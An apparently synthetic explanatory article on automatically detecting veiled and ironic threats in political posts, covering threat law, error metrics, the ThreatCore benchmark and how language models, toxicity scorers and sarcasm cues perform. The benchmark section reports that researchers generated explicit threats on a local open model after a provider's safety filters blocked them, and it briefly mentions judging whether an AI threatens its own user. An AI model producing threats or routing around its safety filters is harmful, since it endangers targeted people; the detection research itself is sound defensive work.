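# Automated detection of ironic and veiled threats in political discussion

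## What a threat is and what a detector has to decide

Automated threat detection uses software to find messages that threaten someone with violence. Social media companies run this software on posts and comments to decide what to remove or send to a human moderator. Police and security staff use it to look for danger to particular people, and researchers use it to measure how much violent talk a platform carries. The software is usually a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as "threat" or "non-threat" and in most cases also gives a score. Threats are hard to detect in political discussion because people exaggerate, joke about violence and use phrases that only their own side fully understands.

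In an invented but ordinary case, a county clerk posts an update on the vote count two days after an election, and a stranger replies, "Keep finding ballots and some of us will come by your house to help you count lol." A detector has to decide whether that reply is a threat.

### Three questions under one label

Whether the reply is a threat depends on what the person asking wants to know. They may want to know what the words convey. A clerk who has had angry phone calls all week will probably read the reply as a warning that a group of people knows where she lives, while a neighbour might read it as a jibe about slow counting. They may instead want to know whether the writer was serious. The "lol" could mark a joke, or it could be there so that the writer can call the reply a joke later. Whether anyone will actually turn up at the house is a third, separate question.

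These questions need different evidence. To work out what the words convey, a reader needs the text, the thread around it and some knowledge of how the likely audience talks. Whether the writer is serious depends on their state of mind, so the useful evidence is the writer's history, any relationship with the clerk, and what the writer did when she objected. Whether anyone will act is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mostly behaviour, such as somebody looking up the address or buying a weapon. The person who acts may not be the writer, because a reader can take a joke as a plan.

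What a message conveys, what its writer intended and whether the writer will act are separate questions. Someone can set out to frighten a clerk without planning any violence, so threat assessors, the professionals who judge whether a person is moving toward violence, distinguish making a threat from posing one. A moderator enforcing a rule against intimidation can often decide from what the words convey, while a prosecutor must also prove something about the writer's state of mind. A sheriff deciding where to send the one spare patrol car wants to know whether the writer is likely to act. A classifier typically gives all of them the same "threat" score, and the meaning of that score depends on which question the people who labelled its training examples had in mind.

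### Explicit, veiled and ironic threats

In an explicit threat, the speaker says openly that they or their allies will harm a target. A veiled threat conveys an intent to harm without stating it. Researchers usually call this an implicit threat in benchmarks, the standard test sets they use to compare systems. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), a benchmark of 21,764 texts, describes implicit threats as lacking direct violent vocabulary such as "kill" and relying on outside context, metaphor or a seemingly mild tone. The reply to the clerk, if it is a threat at all, is a veiled one.

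An ironic threat consists of threatening words that the speaker offers as a joke, as sarcasm or as exaggeration. The other two terms describe wording, so an ironic threat can also fall under either of them. In January 2010, snow closed an English airport from which Paul Chambers planned to fly to Belfast. He tweeted, as the media law blog Inforrm (2012) recounts, that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I'm blowing the airport sky high!" The wording was explicit, but he meant it as a joke. In this usage, a threat offered as a joke is ironic whether or not the speaker intends harm, since people who do can also add a "lol".

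Bruni and colleagues define a threat as a statement "intended to announce harm, injury, or punishment to a target" that serves mainly to intimidate or coerce. This definition includes the speaker's purpose, but the two annotators who applied it, a doctoral candidate and a master's student, had only the texts to judge from. They agreed closely on the texts from existing collections, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that two readers with the same written guidelines understand a text in the same way, but much weaker evidence that they have identified what the speaker intended. The benchmark also has no class for ironic threats, so annotators have to label each joke about violence as a threat or a non-threat.

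Several kinds of hostile political speech are close to threats without being threats. The closest is the wish for harm. Someone who says "I hope he chokes" would welcome the harm but does not say that anyone will cause it. Courts have sometimes ignored this difference. Justice William O. Douglas, concurring in the US Supreme Court's *Watts v. United States* (1969), listed convictions under the federal law against threatening the president. One man had said that he wished Woodrow Wilson was in hell and that he would put him there if he had the power. Another case concerned posters that urged passers-by to hang Franklin Roosevelt.

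Praising past violence, for example by calling an assassin a hero, does not announce future violence, but the same remark can become a veiled threat when someone sends it to an official in the victim's old job. In incitement, the speaker urges others to commit violence, whereas a threatener addresses or targets the victim. US law has a separate test for incitement. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker directs it at producing imminent lawless action and it is likely to succeed. The cases below show that likelihood does not matter in the same way for threats.

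Calls to jail or remove an official cause the most trouble in practice because they are so common. Bruni and colleagues re-examined a set of Telegram messages called ThreatGram101, in which 4,658 messages were labelled "judicial threat". They moved 4,510 of these to non-threat because slogans such as "Lock her up!" lack an explicit intent to harm or coerce. The result seems right, but the definition does not quite require it, since it counts the announcement of "punishment" as a threat. A label based on the words alone will also treat a chanting crowd, which is asking prosecutors and courts to act, the same as a sheriff who says those words to a political opponent and could carry them out. Calls for removal are no easier to label. *Numbers, Seashells, and Social Media* (Calvert, 2026) explains that the point in dispute in the prosecution of the former FBI director James Comey is whether "86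 47" calls for Donald Trump, the 47th president, to leave office or to die.

### True threats in US law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from punishing most speech, including most ugly political speech, but "true threats" are one of the exceptions. Judges have spent more than half a century working out what counts as one, and their main decisions correspond fairly well to the questions that the reply to the clerk raised.

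Robert Watts was 18 when he joined a discussion group at a rally in Washington in August 1966. He told the group that he had received his draft classification and would not go. If the army ever made him carry a rifle, he added, "the first man I want to get in my sights is L. B. J.", meaning President Lyndon B. Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president, but the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction and called the remark "political hyperbole". The Court considered that Watts spoke in a political debate, that he made the statement conditional on an induction he had vowed would never happen, and how his listeners reacted (his lawyer said that both Watts and the crowd had laughed). The justices left the law in place. They expressed "grave doubts" about an older view that a speaker is guilty if he voluntarily utters the words with an apparent determination to carry them out.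 They did not settle what state of mind the law required, because the government first had to prove that there was a threat, and on these facts it could not. *Watts* is therefore a decision about what words convey, and almost all the evidence that decided it, such as the listeners' reaction, was outside the sentence.

*Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned two incidents of cross burning, a traditional Ku Klux Klan signal. Barry Black had led a Klan rally on private property where a cross burned, and in a separate incident two other men burned one on a Black neighbour's lawn. Virginia's law banned cross burning with intent to intimidate and treated the burning itself as initial evidence of that intent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's opinion (in Teaching American History's edition of *Virginia v. Black*) accepted the ban but rejected the rule about evidence, because a cross burned at a rally,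 unlike one on a neighbour's lawn, may express ideology or group solidarity rather than an intent to terrify. The opinion also defined a true threat, in words courts still quote, as one where "the speaker means to communicate a serious expression of an intent" to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not intend to carry out the threat, since the law protects people from fear and the disruption it causes as well as from violence.

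Under *Black*, a statement can be a threat whether or not the speaker intends to carry it out. The decision left unclear whether a speaker who "means to communicate" a serious intent must want to frighten someone or only mean to say the words. A detector that flags every post containing a noose or a guillotine infers intent from the symbol alone, as Virginia's lawmakers did in the provision that was rejected, although a flag has milder consequences than a conviction.

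The Court's first case on online threats involved Anthony Elonis. After his wife left him, he posted violent "rap" lyrics on Facebook under the name Tone Dougie, often with disclaimers that they were fictitious. In one post he adapted a comedy sketch about how it is illegal to say you want to kill the president. He replaced the president with his wife and added accurate details of her house, including where someone might fire a mortar from. She testified that she was extremely afraid. The trial judge told the jury to ask whether a reasonable person would expect others to take the posts as threats, and the jury convicted him on four of five counts.

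In the US Supreme Court's *Elonis v. United States* (2015), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that dictionary definitions of "threat" "speak to what the statement conveys—not to the mental state of the author", two things the trial had conflated. Someone who opens an anonymous letter reading "I'm going to kill you" has received a threat even if the sender believed it would pass as a joke. But the Court held that negligence is not enough for a conviction under the federal statute, contrary to the view of nine federal appeals courts. A speaker is negligent if a reasonable person would have seen the threat, even if the speaker did not. A speaker who wants to threaten, or knows that readers will see a threat, is guilty. The majority declined to say whether recklessness would be enough and did not address the First Amendment. Justice Clarence Thomas complained in dissent that this left everyone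 "from appellate judges to everyday Facebook users" in uncertainty.

Eight years later, the Court filled the gap in *Counterman v. Colorado*, by a vote of 7–2. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages over two years to a musician, Coles Whalen. She never answered, and when she blocked his accounts he opened new ones. Some messages were crude abuse. Others look almost innocent in isolation, such as "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", which Roberts joked at the hearing he could not promise he had never said. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, the Court held that prosecutors have to show that the speaker was aware, at least to some degree, that the words were threatening, and that recklessness is enough. A speaker is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial risk that others will take the words as a threat of violence.

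Under the recklessness standard in *Counterman*, a person who posts a joke knowing that it may well terrify its target can be guilty. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion presented this standard as a compromise between preventing the harm that threats do and limiting the danger that fear of a mistaken prosecution will keep people quiet about public matters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought recklessness too low a bar for threat cases in general and worried about drunken jokes and teenagers who send each other violent lyrics. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wanted no such mental requirement, arguing that a reasonable listener who knows the whole context already screens out hyperbole. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* (2025), a law-review note, sides with the view that recklessness "sweeps in too much conduct".

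The practical effects of *Counterman* so far look modest. Birnholtz and Kugler (2026), in *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech*, found that the decision had overturned no federal convictions and had barely changed the instructions that federal juries receive. Some state courts have vacated convictions because the jury instructions fell short of the new standard. It was also an unusual case for setting a standard on threats, because the jury had convicted Counterman of stalking after prosecutors dropped the charge that rested on credible threats. The accumulation of messages was what frightened Whalen, and a classifier that scores one message at a time would have captured very little of it.

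English judges also ask about both meaning and intent, but they apply a statute about menace, without a constitutional category of true threats. Magistrates convicted Chambers, whose message concerned the closed airport, of sending a message of a "menacing character" under section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, and the Crown Court at Doncaster upheld the conviction. The High Court quashed it in *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012). According to the summary in LCCSA's *[2012] EWHC 2157 (Admin)* (2012), a message lacks menace if it creates no fear or apprehension in those who receive it or might reasonably be expected to see it. The judges added, according to LawTeacher's *Chambers v DPP*, that he had intended a joke, "even if a poor joke in bad taste", so the mental element was also missing. Section 127 is still in force, and the Online Safety Act 2023 has added new communications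 offences.

None of these courts had to decide whether the speaker was going to act. That is sensible in criminal law, which can punish the fear a threat causes without proving a plan. But even if a detector matched the legal definition perfectly, the sheriff still couldn't tell from its output whether to send a car.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

However its task is defined, a detector will miss some threats and flag some harmless posts. Researchers describe these errors with a few common measures, which are easier to remember with a worked example.

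A realistic example needs a realistic share of violent posts. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (2025) offers one: of 30,000 posts, a majority of the human coders judged 243 to be violent, or 0.8%. The share ran from 0.12% on Reddit, which has moderators and forbids violent content, to 1.56% on Parler. Suppose, then, that 10,000 people reply to election officials, that 80 of the replies are threats, and that a hypothetical classifier sorts them like this:

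| | Threat | Not a threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,740 | 9,760 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are threats, here 60 of 240, or 0.25. Recall is the share of threats that the classifier flags, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 180 of 9,920, or about 1.8%. This rate is easy to confuse with precision, but three out of four flags are wrong even though the classifier leaves more than 98% of harmless posts unflagged. Accuracy, the share of all posts sorted correctly, is close to useless here because this classifier scores 98%, while a program that never flagged anything would score 99.2%.

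F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the table this comes to 0.375, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so a system needs both good precision and good recall to get a good F1. Bruni and colleagues tested Perspective API, a widely used commercial service that scores text for toxicity and threats, and counted a text as flagged when its threat score reached 0.7. For explicit threats they measured a precision of 0.962 and a recall of 0.221. The service's flags were nearly always right, but it missed more than three-quarters of the explicit threats, so its F1 was only 0.36.

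All of these figures depend on annotators' labels. The "threat" heading in the table's first column means a post that annotators called a threat, usually after reading little besides the text. A recall of 0.75 means that the detector caught three-quarters of the posts labeled as threats, which doesn't imply that it caught three-quarters of the people who were serious, much less of those who would have acted.

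### Why elections raise the stakes

On 15 October 2026, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections, the FBI (2026) published a notice about threats to election workers. The bureau warned that such threats endanger both the workers and the stability of the electoral process. It defines election workers broadly, from secretaries of state to contractors, vendors and polling station volunteers, and says it takes all threats of violence against them seriously, whether made by telephone, email, social media or in person. It asks the public to send in screenshots, names, dates and locations.

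The breadth of that list matters for detection. A volunteer who counts ballots doesn't have a president's bodyguards or staff to read her mail. If she is threatened, she may stay home next time, which harms the election even if nobody ever intended to touch her. O'Connor wrote about this kind of fear and disruption in *Black*, and it makes missing a threat a serious error. False positives also do more harm during an election, when people most need to be able to attack officials in strong terms. The justices in *Watts* interpreted the threat statute in light of a national commitment to debate that is "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open". The 180 harmless replies in the table are political speech, and some may be fair complaints about how the clerk ran the count.

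Wording alone often does little to distinguish a threat from ordinary political argument. On election day 2026, PBS News' *Man charged with mailing hundreds of letters containing powder to officials* (2026) reported a federal case against an Oklahoma City man. The authorities accuse him of sending public officials hundreds of letters ahead of the 2024 and 2026 elections. The letters carried ominous warnings about treason, a common accusation in online political argument, but the envelopes also contained white powder.

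## How models detect veiled threats in text

The reply to the county clerk, in which a stranger offers to come by her house with some friends and help her count, contains no violent words. If it is a threat, readers have to infer that from the idea of strangers turning up at an official's home during a disputed count. Developers have tried to detect such threats with methods ranging from lists of violent words to language models that follow written instructions. The newer methods catch far more veiled threats, but some also flag most of the harmless political talk in the tests described below.

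### Violent words and word pairs

The simplest detector checks a text for words on a list, such as "kill", "shoot" and "bomb". It flags a voter's complaint that the queue is killing her but misses the reply to the clerk. A stricter rule also requires an aggressor and a target, so it matches "we will shoot you" but not "killing me".

Hammer (2017), in *Automatic Detection of Hateful Comments in Online Discussion*, built a statistical version of this rule. The material was 24,840 sentences from comments under eight YouTube videos on religious and political subjects, and an annotator had marked 1,469 of them as threatening violence or sympathising with it. Hammer's program picked out about 300 words that correlated with the violent label and recorded which of them occurred together in a sentence. A pair counted for more when the words stood close together. With d words between them, its weight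 was

w = 1 ÷ (d + 1)

In "we will burn it down", one word separates "we" from "burn", so the pair gets a weight of 1/2. In "we hope that they burn", three words separate them, so the weight is 1/4. A regression model then turned the weights into a probability that the sentence was violent.

When Hammer set the threshold so that the program flagged 5% of the harmless sentences, it missed about 10% of the violent ones, compared with 14% for a version that used single words. Harmless sentences outnumbered violent ones by about sixteen to one, so only 57% of the flags were correct. The training labels also made veiled threats harder to detect, because annotators marked a sentence as not violent whenever they could not decide. The strongest predictors of violence included "kill" and "nuke", but also "deport" and "deported", which are ordinary policy terms in an election campaign. The pair "I"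 and "die" came from sentences such as "I would love to see them die", which is a wish for harm, not a threat.

Wester, Øvrelid and colleagues (2016), in *Threat detection in online discussions*, used a version of the same YouTube corpus and gave their classifiers parsed sentence structure and information about related word meanings. These additions did not improve on plain words and short word sequences, which reached a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.64 on held-out sentences. Some of the false alarms came from comments that used several threatening words in a harmless context. A parser can identify "some of us" as the subject of "come", but the sentence's grammar does not show that the visit is a threat.

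Such classifiers work to some extent on platforms they were not trained on. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* tested a simple word-counting classifier on samples in which half the texts were violent, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. When trained on posts from Reddit, Parler and an incel forum, it classified 72.3% of YouTube sentences correctly. When trained on the YouTube sentences and tested on the other posts, it classified 68.0% correctly. The violent posts it missed often used euphemisms or coded language. It also had trouble with allusions to guillotines and past revolutions, and with threats inside long, otherwise peaceful posts.

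### ThreatCore

These results are hard to compare with newer ones because each research group defined threats differently. For the ThreatCore benchmark, published in May 2026, Bruni and colleagues took texts labelled as threats, or as something similar such as "violence", from seven public datasets. They relabelled each text as an explicit threat, an implicit threat or a non-threat, using the single definition quoted earlier.

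Bruni and colleagues rejected many of the old labels. In a collection of tweets called Latent Hatred, 666 were labelled "threatening", and they accepted only 213 of those as threats. Another set of tweets separated sexist from non-sexist threats. They kept 890 of its 900 sexist threats but only 93 of its 1,193 non-sexist ones, most of which were insults. They left out an eighth dataset because only 21 of its 4,088 targeted insults were threats. The largest change was to the Telegram "judicial threats", nearly all of which they relabelled as non-threats.

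This left 15,691 texts, of which only about 800 were veiled threats, more than half of them from Telegram. Because 800 seemed too few for a fair test, Bruni and colleagues used language models to generate 6,073 more texts. They used Grok-3 for the texts meant as veiled threats. Its provider's safety filters interfered with generating explicit threats, so they ran Qwen2.5, a small open model, on their own computers for those. Some of the veiled threats allude to crimes, accidents or disasters that happened after the models' training data ended, so that a model would have to rely on the wording instead of training data about the event. The same two annotators then labelled every generated text and classed 532 as harmless.

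By class, the finished benchmark's 21,764 texts are roughly 7,500 explicit threats, 4,900 veiled threats and 9,300 non-threats.

### Toxicity scorers and zero-shot classifiers

A toxicity scorer takes a comment and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of several qualities. Perspective API, the best-known example, scores insult, profanity and threat, among others. Its *How it Works* describes the scores as estimates of the impact a text may have on a conversation. With a cut-off of 0.7, Perspective API flagged 0.5% of the veiled threats in ThreatCore, or about 25 out of 4,900, and fewer than 1% of the harmless texts. A lower cut-off would have caught more of the veiled threats, but Bruni and colleagues report only this one, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the scores and how much from the cut-off.

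Veiled threats can distort research that relies on Perspective's threat score. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) uses Perspective's scores to help compare conservative discussion on Truth Social and Reddit, and argues that the comparison is still valid because any bias in the tool affects both platforms equally. That holds only if users of both platforms veil their threats equally often. Where moderators delete explicit threats, some users may switch to hints, which would lower the threat score even if they made as many threats as before.

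Perspective API will run until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, will not directly help users move to another tool. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for the fields that used it for measurement.

A zero-shot classifier needs no training examples of threats. For each class, it estimates how well a sentence such as "This text belongs to class implicit threat" follows from the text, then picks the class that fits best. Bruni and colleagues tried one called ModernBERT, which found 90% of the veiled threats but recognised only 9% of the harmless texts as harmless. Its precision on veiled threats was 0.33, compared with 0.23 for labelling every text a veiled threat. The classifier received only the names of the three classes, with no explanation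 of what makes a threat implicit, and this probably caused some of its errors. Bruni and colleagues report a macro-F1 (the average of the three classes' F1 scores) of 0.502 for ModernBERT, but the class scores they print average 0.353, barely above Perspective's 0.333.

### Prompted language models

A developer using a large language model can put the definition and worked examples in the prompt, the written instruction that accompanies each text. The model returns a label and, on request, a reason for it. Bruni and colleagues tried five prompts on each of six models and reported each model's best result. The lower part of this table gives the results for a two-step method, explained in the next part of this section.

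| System | Recall, explicit threats | Recall, veiled threats | Precision, veiled threats | Recall, non-threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.221 | 0.005 | 0.283 | 0.993 |
| ModernBERT | 0.402 | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.092 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.632 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.737 | 0.839 | 0.482 | 0.562 |
| Grok-3 | 0.568 | 0.607 | 0.672 | 0.833 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.734 | 0.456 | 0.337 | 0.858 |
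| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.699 | 0.741 | 0.513 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.651 | 0.891 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Phi-4 with role labelling | 0.674 | 0.906 | 0.640 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5 with role labelling | 0.766 | 0.843 | 0.618 | 0.575 |
| GPT-oss with role labelling | 0.760 | 0.605 | 0.743 | 0.683 |
| Llama 3.3 with role labelling | 0.727 | 0.687 | 0.509 | 0.629 |

Every language model found far more veiled threats than Perspective did. Llama 3.3 found 89% of them, but it correctly labelled only 32% of the non-threats as harmless. A model can have low recall for one type of threat because it confused veiled threats with explicit ones, which a moderator might not mind. If either threat label counts as a flag, the scores imply that Llama 3.3 missed only about 2% of all threats but flagged 68% of the harmless texts. Grok-3 missed about 24% of threats and flagged 17% of the harmless texts. GPT-oss, which had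 the best macro-F1 of the six models at 0.721, fell between them.

A prompt can settle questions that a class name leaves open. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a model judge a rubric for a related problem, detecting whether an AI system threatens its own user. The rubric counts phrases like "it would be a shame if" as veiled threats when the context makes clear what the speaker could damage. It excludes descriptions of threats that other people have made. A detector for political posts needs the same exclusion, or it will flag a clerk who publishes the threatening messages she has received.

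Other settings affect the results in ways that are harder to justify. In *Close to Human-Level Agreement*, Matter, Schirmer and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to sort posts from a large incel forum into explicitly violent, implicitly violent and non-violent. Their implicit class is broader than veiled threats and includes sneers and approval of violence. The results improved significantly when the prompt said the posts came from an incel forum. To save money, they also put several posts into each request. GPT-4 labelled 14% of posts implicitly violent when each request held ten posts, but only 2% when it held two hundred. The explicit share fell much less steeply, from 28% to 16%. They settled on fifty posts per request, where the proportions came closest to those of their human coders.

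These results came from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well be more consistent. Still, the estimated amount of veiled violence in a forum changed sevenfold with the batch size, which has nothing to do with the forum. Researchers who report such estimates should also report the batch size.

### Extracting the actor, the action and the victim

Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom in a sentence. Bruni and colleagues used it as a first step, prompting a language model to name the actor who would cause the harm, the harmful action and the victim. They then gave these roles to the classifying model along with the original text. For the reply to the clerk, the actor would be "some of us" and the victim the clerk. The language model might name the action as "come by your house", or as something like "attack her at home".

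A conventional parser could not produce the second answer, because those words do not appear in the text. A language model can infer an action that the writer only hinted at, as readers must do to understand a veiled threat. For the same reason, a model prompted to identify a harmful action may supply one where the text implies none.

The extra step appears to have greatly improved the results of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its recall on veiled threats rose from 0.456 to 0.906 and its precision from 0.337 to 0.640, while its recall on non-threats fell from 0.858 to 0.795. Its macro-F1 of 0.773 was the highest of any system tested. Qwen2.5 also improved, but GPT-oss and Llama 3.3 found fewer veiled threats than before. Llama offset this by recognising nearly twice as many harmless texts.

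Phi-4's starting figures also don't match the size of the benchmark. Multiplying the size of a class by a model's recall and dividing by its precision gives the number of texts the model placed in that class. For every other language model in the table, the three classes add up to within half a per cent of the benchmark's 21,764 texts, but for Phi-4 without role labelling they add up to about 23,000. Its scores fit much better with the 15,691 texts from the older datasets, before the synthetic ones were added. If Bruni and colleagues tested it on those alone, the figures of 0.456 and 0.906 come from different tests, and the apparent doubling is weak evidence for the effect of role labelling. The mismatch may instead arise because the published figures are averages over five runs, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

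Bruni and colleagues could not use role labelling with either of the commercial models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-3. Role labelling requires a model to write out the harmful action, and the safety filters of the service they used to access the models blocked violent output.

### Calls for prison flagged as threats

On political posts, the models mistake calls for arrest or imprisonment for threats. They labelled "lock her up!!" and "All the FBI should be put in prison" as threats, although the annotators had classed both as harmless. Even with role labelling, they classed a demand to arrest and remove an "illegitimate" office-holder as a veiled threat. Role labelling doesn't help here because an arrest is done to a person against their will, so the sentence has an action and a victim. The demand leaves out the actor, who would be the police or a court.

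These slogans strongly affect the scores. The 4,510 relabelled Telegram messages make up nearly half of the non-threats in ThreatCore, so the last column of the table largely measures how each model treats demands for punishment. Nearly all the other non-threats are also texts that some earlier annotator had called threatening or violent. Llama 3.3 would presumably flag much less than 68% of ordinary replies to a post about vote counting, but the figure may be about right for angry replies about who belongs in jail.

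It is also not entirely clear what Bruni and colleagues count as a threat. Their benchmark labels "He needs to be tortured" as an explicit threat, but the speaker doesn't say that anybody will torture him, so the sentence is closer to a wish or a call for violence. In practice, it seems to differ from "lock her up" because torture is violent and unlawful, whereas imprisonment can follow from a trial. That distinction is sensible for moderation, but the definition doesn't make it, since it also covers punishment.

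In *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse*, Gerard, Mendelsohn and Lerman (2026) studied how hostility toward social groups developed around the 2024 US presidential election, using 2.86 million posts from Twitter/X, TikTok and Truth Social. One of their six labels, "action orientation", covers calls to exclude, imprison or deport members of a group, such as a demand to detain and deport "criminal illegal aliens". This label is useful for tracing hostile rhetoric, but a threat detector trained on it would flag support for a government's immigration policy.

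Gerard and colleagues compared five open models on a hand-checked sample of 600 items, and these models also tended to over-flag. Across the six labels, the models found between 93% and 99.5% of the hostile rhetoric, with precision between 0.44 and 0.70. Since 44% of the items were hostile, the weakest model was no more precise than a program that flagged everything.

Some errors run in the other direction. In another example from Bruni and colleagues, a writer says that non-binary people need to be shot but stretches the word "shot" with repeated letters. Models failed to label this as an explicit threat, possibly because the odd spelling resembles sarcasm.

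### Weaknesses of the benchmark

About five in six of ThreatCore's veiled threats are synthetic. Grok-3 generated most of them and is also one of the models tested, but the results give little sign that it recognises its own writing more easily. It found only 61% of the veiled threats, fewer than four of the other five language models did with a plain prompt. A more serious concern is that thousands of texts generated by one model may resemble each other more than they resemble what people post. Bruni and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic texts may differ from real ones in length, word choice and style.

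The published results don't separate the synthetic veiled threats from the 800 or so that came from existing datasets, which are the ones that matter to a platform. A model could therefore have reached Llama's 89% by finding every synthetic example and only a third of the others. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the figures don't rule it out.

The two annotators saw only the texts, and they agreed even more closely on the synthetic ones (a kappa of 0.96) than on the rest. They would have judged a message harmless if it was threatening only because of what came before it, and the benchmark would count a model as correct for doing the same. The remaining veiled threats are recognizable without context, which probably makes the task easier than a moderator's. Choosing the best of five prompts for each model after seeing the results also inflates the scores slightly.

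The selection of models in the benchmark probably makes language models look worse than they now are. All six date from 2024 or 2025, and several are small enough to run on a single workstation. Bruni and colleagues left out larger open models because they lacked the hardware to run them. A recall of 0.6 or 0.9 from this group therefore doesn't show the limit of what a current model can do.

The nearest evidence on models from 2026 concerns a different task, judging whether a text respects a particular culture's values. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) examined the combinations of language and subject on which four models did worst. There, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly raised false alarms, for example by treating common rhetorical conventions as indoctrination. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus more often missed subtle violations, including harmful statements veiled by word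 substitution. Because these results come from each model's weakest areas, they don't measure how often it errs overall. They suggest, however, that stronger models can still differ in whether they tend toward false alarms or missed violations, and that a platform that changes its model may also change who gets flagged.

### Adding background and conversation

When a veiled threat depends on knowledge outside the text, one remedy is to give the model that knowledge. Brook and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, tried this on Latent Hatred, a set of 21,480 tweets from known hate-group accounts. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to write a short paragraph of background for each tweet, explaining obscure names, relevant events and any implied meaning or sarcasm. The prompt did not mention hate speech, so that the background would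 be less likely to reveal whether the tweet was hateful. A second program converted the tweet and the background separately into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and a small trained classifier used both lists to classify the tweet.

The gains were modest. Macro-F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.75 on the simple question of whether a tweet was hateful, and F1 on the "threatening" type rose from 0.57 to 0.61 when the classifier had to sort implicitly hateful tweets by type. Gemini did much worse when Brook and Markov asked it to choose the type directly, with an F1 of 0.11 on threatening tweets.

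That last figure is weaker evidence for training a classifier than it appears, because Bruni and colleagues later rejected about two-thirds of the same 666 "threatening" tweets. A classifier trained on the collection can learn its annotators' habits, including the questionable ones. A model given only the word "threatening" would score lower for applying its ordinary meaning. Brook and Markov themselves found many doubtful labels in the collection.

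Background also caused new errors. The classifier correctly flagged "yes kill all christians" on its own, but missed it when a paragraph about the history of Christianity was added. Another tweet warned that becoming a "groyper", a follower of a far-right movement, ruins your life. Adding a description of the movement's ideology led the classifier to label the warning hateful. In total, background caused the classifier to miss 158 hateful tweets it had caught without it and to flag 187 harmless ones it had not flagged before, although corrections elsewhere outweighed these errors.

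The surrounding conversation is another kind of context, and probably a more useful one for interpreting the reply to the clerk. Brook and Markov describe an earlier experiment by Menini and colleagues in which annotators labelled 18% of posts as abusive without the surrounding conversation and 10% with it. But when Menini and colleagues gave a classifier the relevant conversation, it performed worse. The annotators evidently used the conversation to recognize that some posts that looked abusive in isolation were not, which the software of 2021 could not do.

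The newer system in *Fine-grained Verbal Attack Detection via a Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer Framework* (2026) is more selective about when it uses the thread. It first checks a comment for an explicit attack, then separately looks for an implicit one, using the result of the first check and a selection of surrounding comments. This division makes sense because a reader needs far more context to recognize a threat in an offer to help count ballots than in "I will shoot you." The system still has to select the earlier comments that matter, and the relevant one may be a post from last week containing an election clerk's address.

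### Jokes in the training labels

Even when annotators can see the whole thread, they have to decide how to label jokes. ThreatCore's annotators had no category for them. The coders for *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* had to treat a post as non-violent if it was satire that mocked violence or the people who use it, or a joke about violence that wasn't meant seriously. They also had to consider the speaker's power. A call for the United States to invade Canada and kill everyone did not count as a threat from an ordinary user, who has no army, but could count as violence if it came from President Trump.

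Both rules depend on facts about the speaker that a post may not contain. The coders practised together on sample posts until they agreed on how to apply the codebook, and three of them then labelled each post. At least one coder still disagreed with the others on 676 of the 30,000 posts, almost three times the 243 that a majority called violent. Common causes included satire, humour, violent metaphors such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate, and conditional statements about what people should do if something happens. The overall agreement, a kappa of 0.48, was far below the 0.91 that ThreatCore's two annotators reached, though the tasks are too different to compare directly.

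A model trained on the majority label gets no information about this uncertainty. If the reply to the clerk had been in the collection, three coders would have voted on whether the "lol" made it a joke, and a two-to-one vote would have given the classifier the same label as a unanimous one.

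## How models recognise sarcasm in political comments

To interpret the "lol" in the reply to the clerk, a model has to judge whether the comment is sarcastic, a problem language researchers have worked on for well over a decade. Sarcasm is a form of irony in which a writer means something other than the literal meaning of the words, usually to express contempt or ridicule. Researchers have collected large sets of sarcastic comments, some from political forums, and recent models score well on several of them. These scores are weaker evidence than they appear that a platform could run a sarcasm detector alongside its threat detector and discard the threats that turn out to be jokes. Even with a perfect sarcasm detector, this approach would fail on some posts.

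### What a model can use

The best-known clue is a clash between the feeling the words express and the situation they describe. "I like to be reprimanded", an example from *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), combines a warm verb with something hardly anyone enjoys. Exaggeration is another clue. In *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017), a simple classifier trained on Reddit comments treated "obviously", "totally" and "how dare" as signs of sarcasm. It treated "lol" and ":)" as signs against it, as it would have treated the "lol" in the reply to the clerk.

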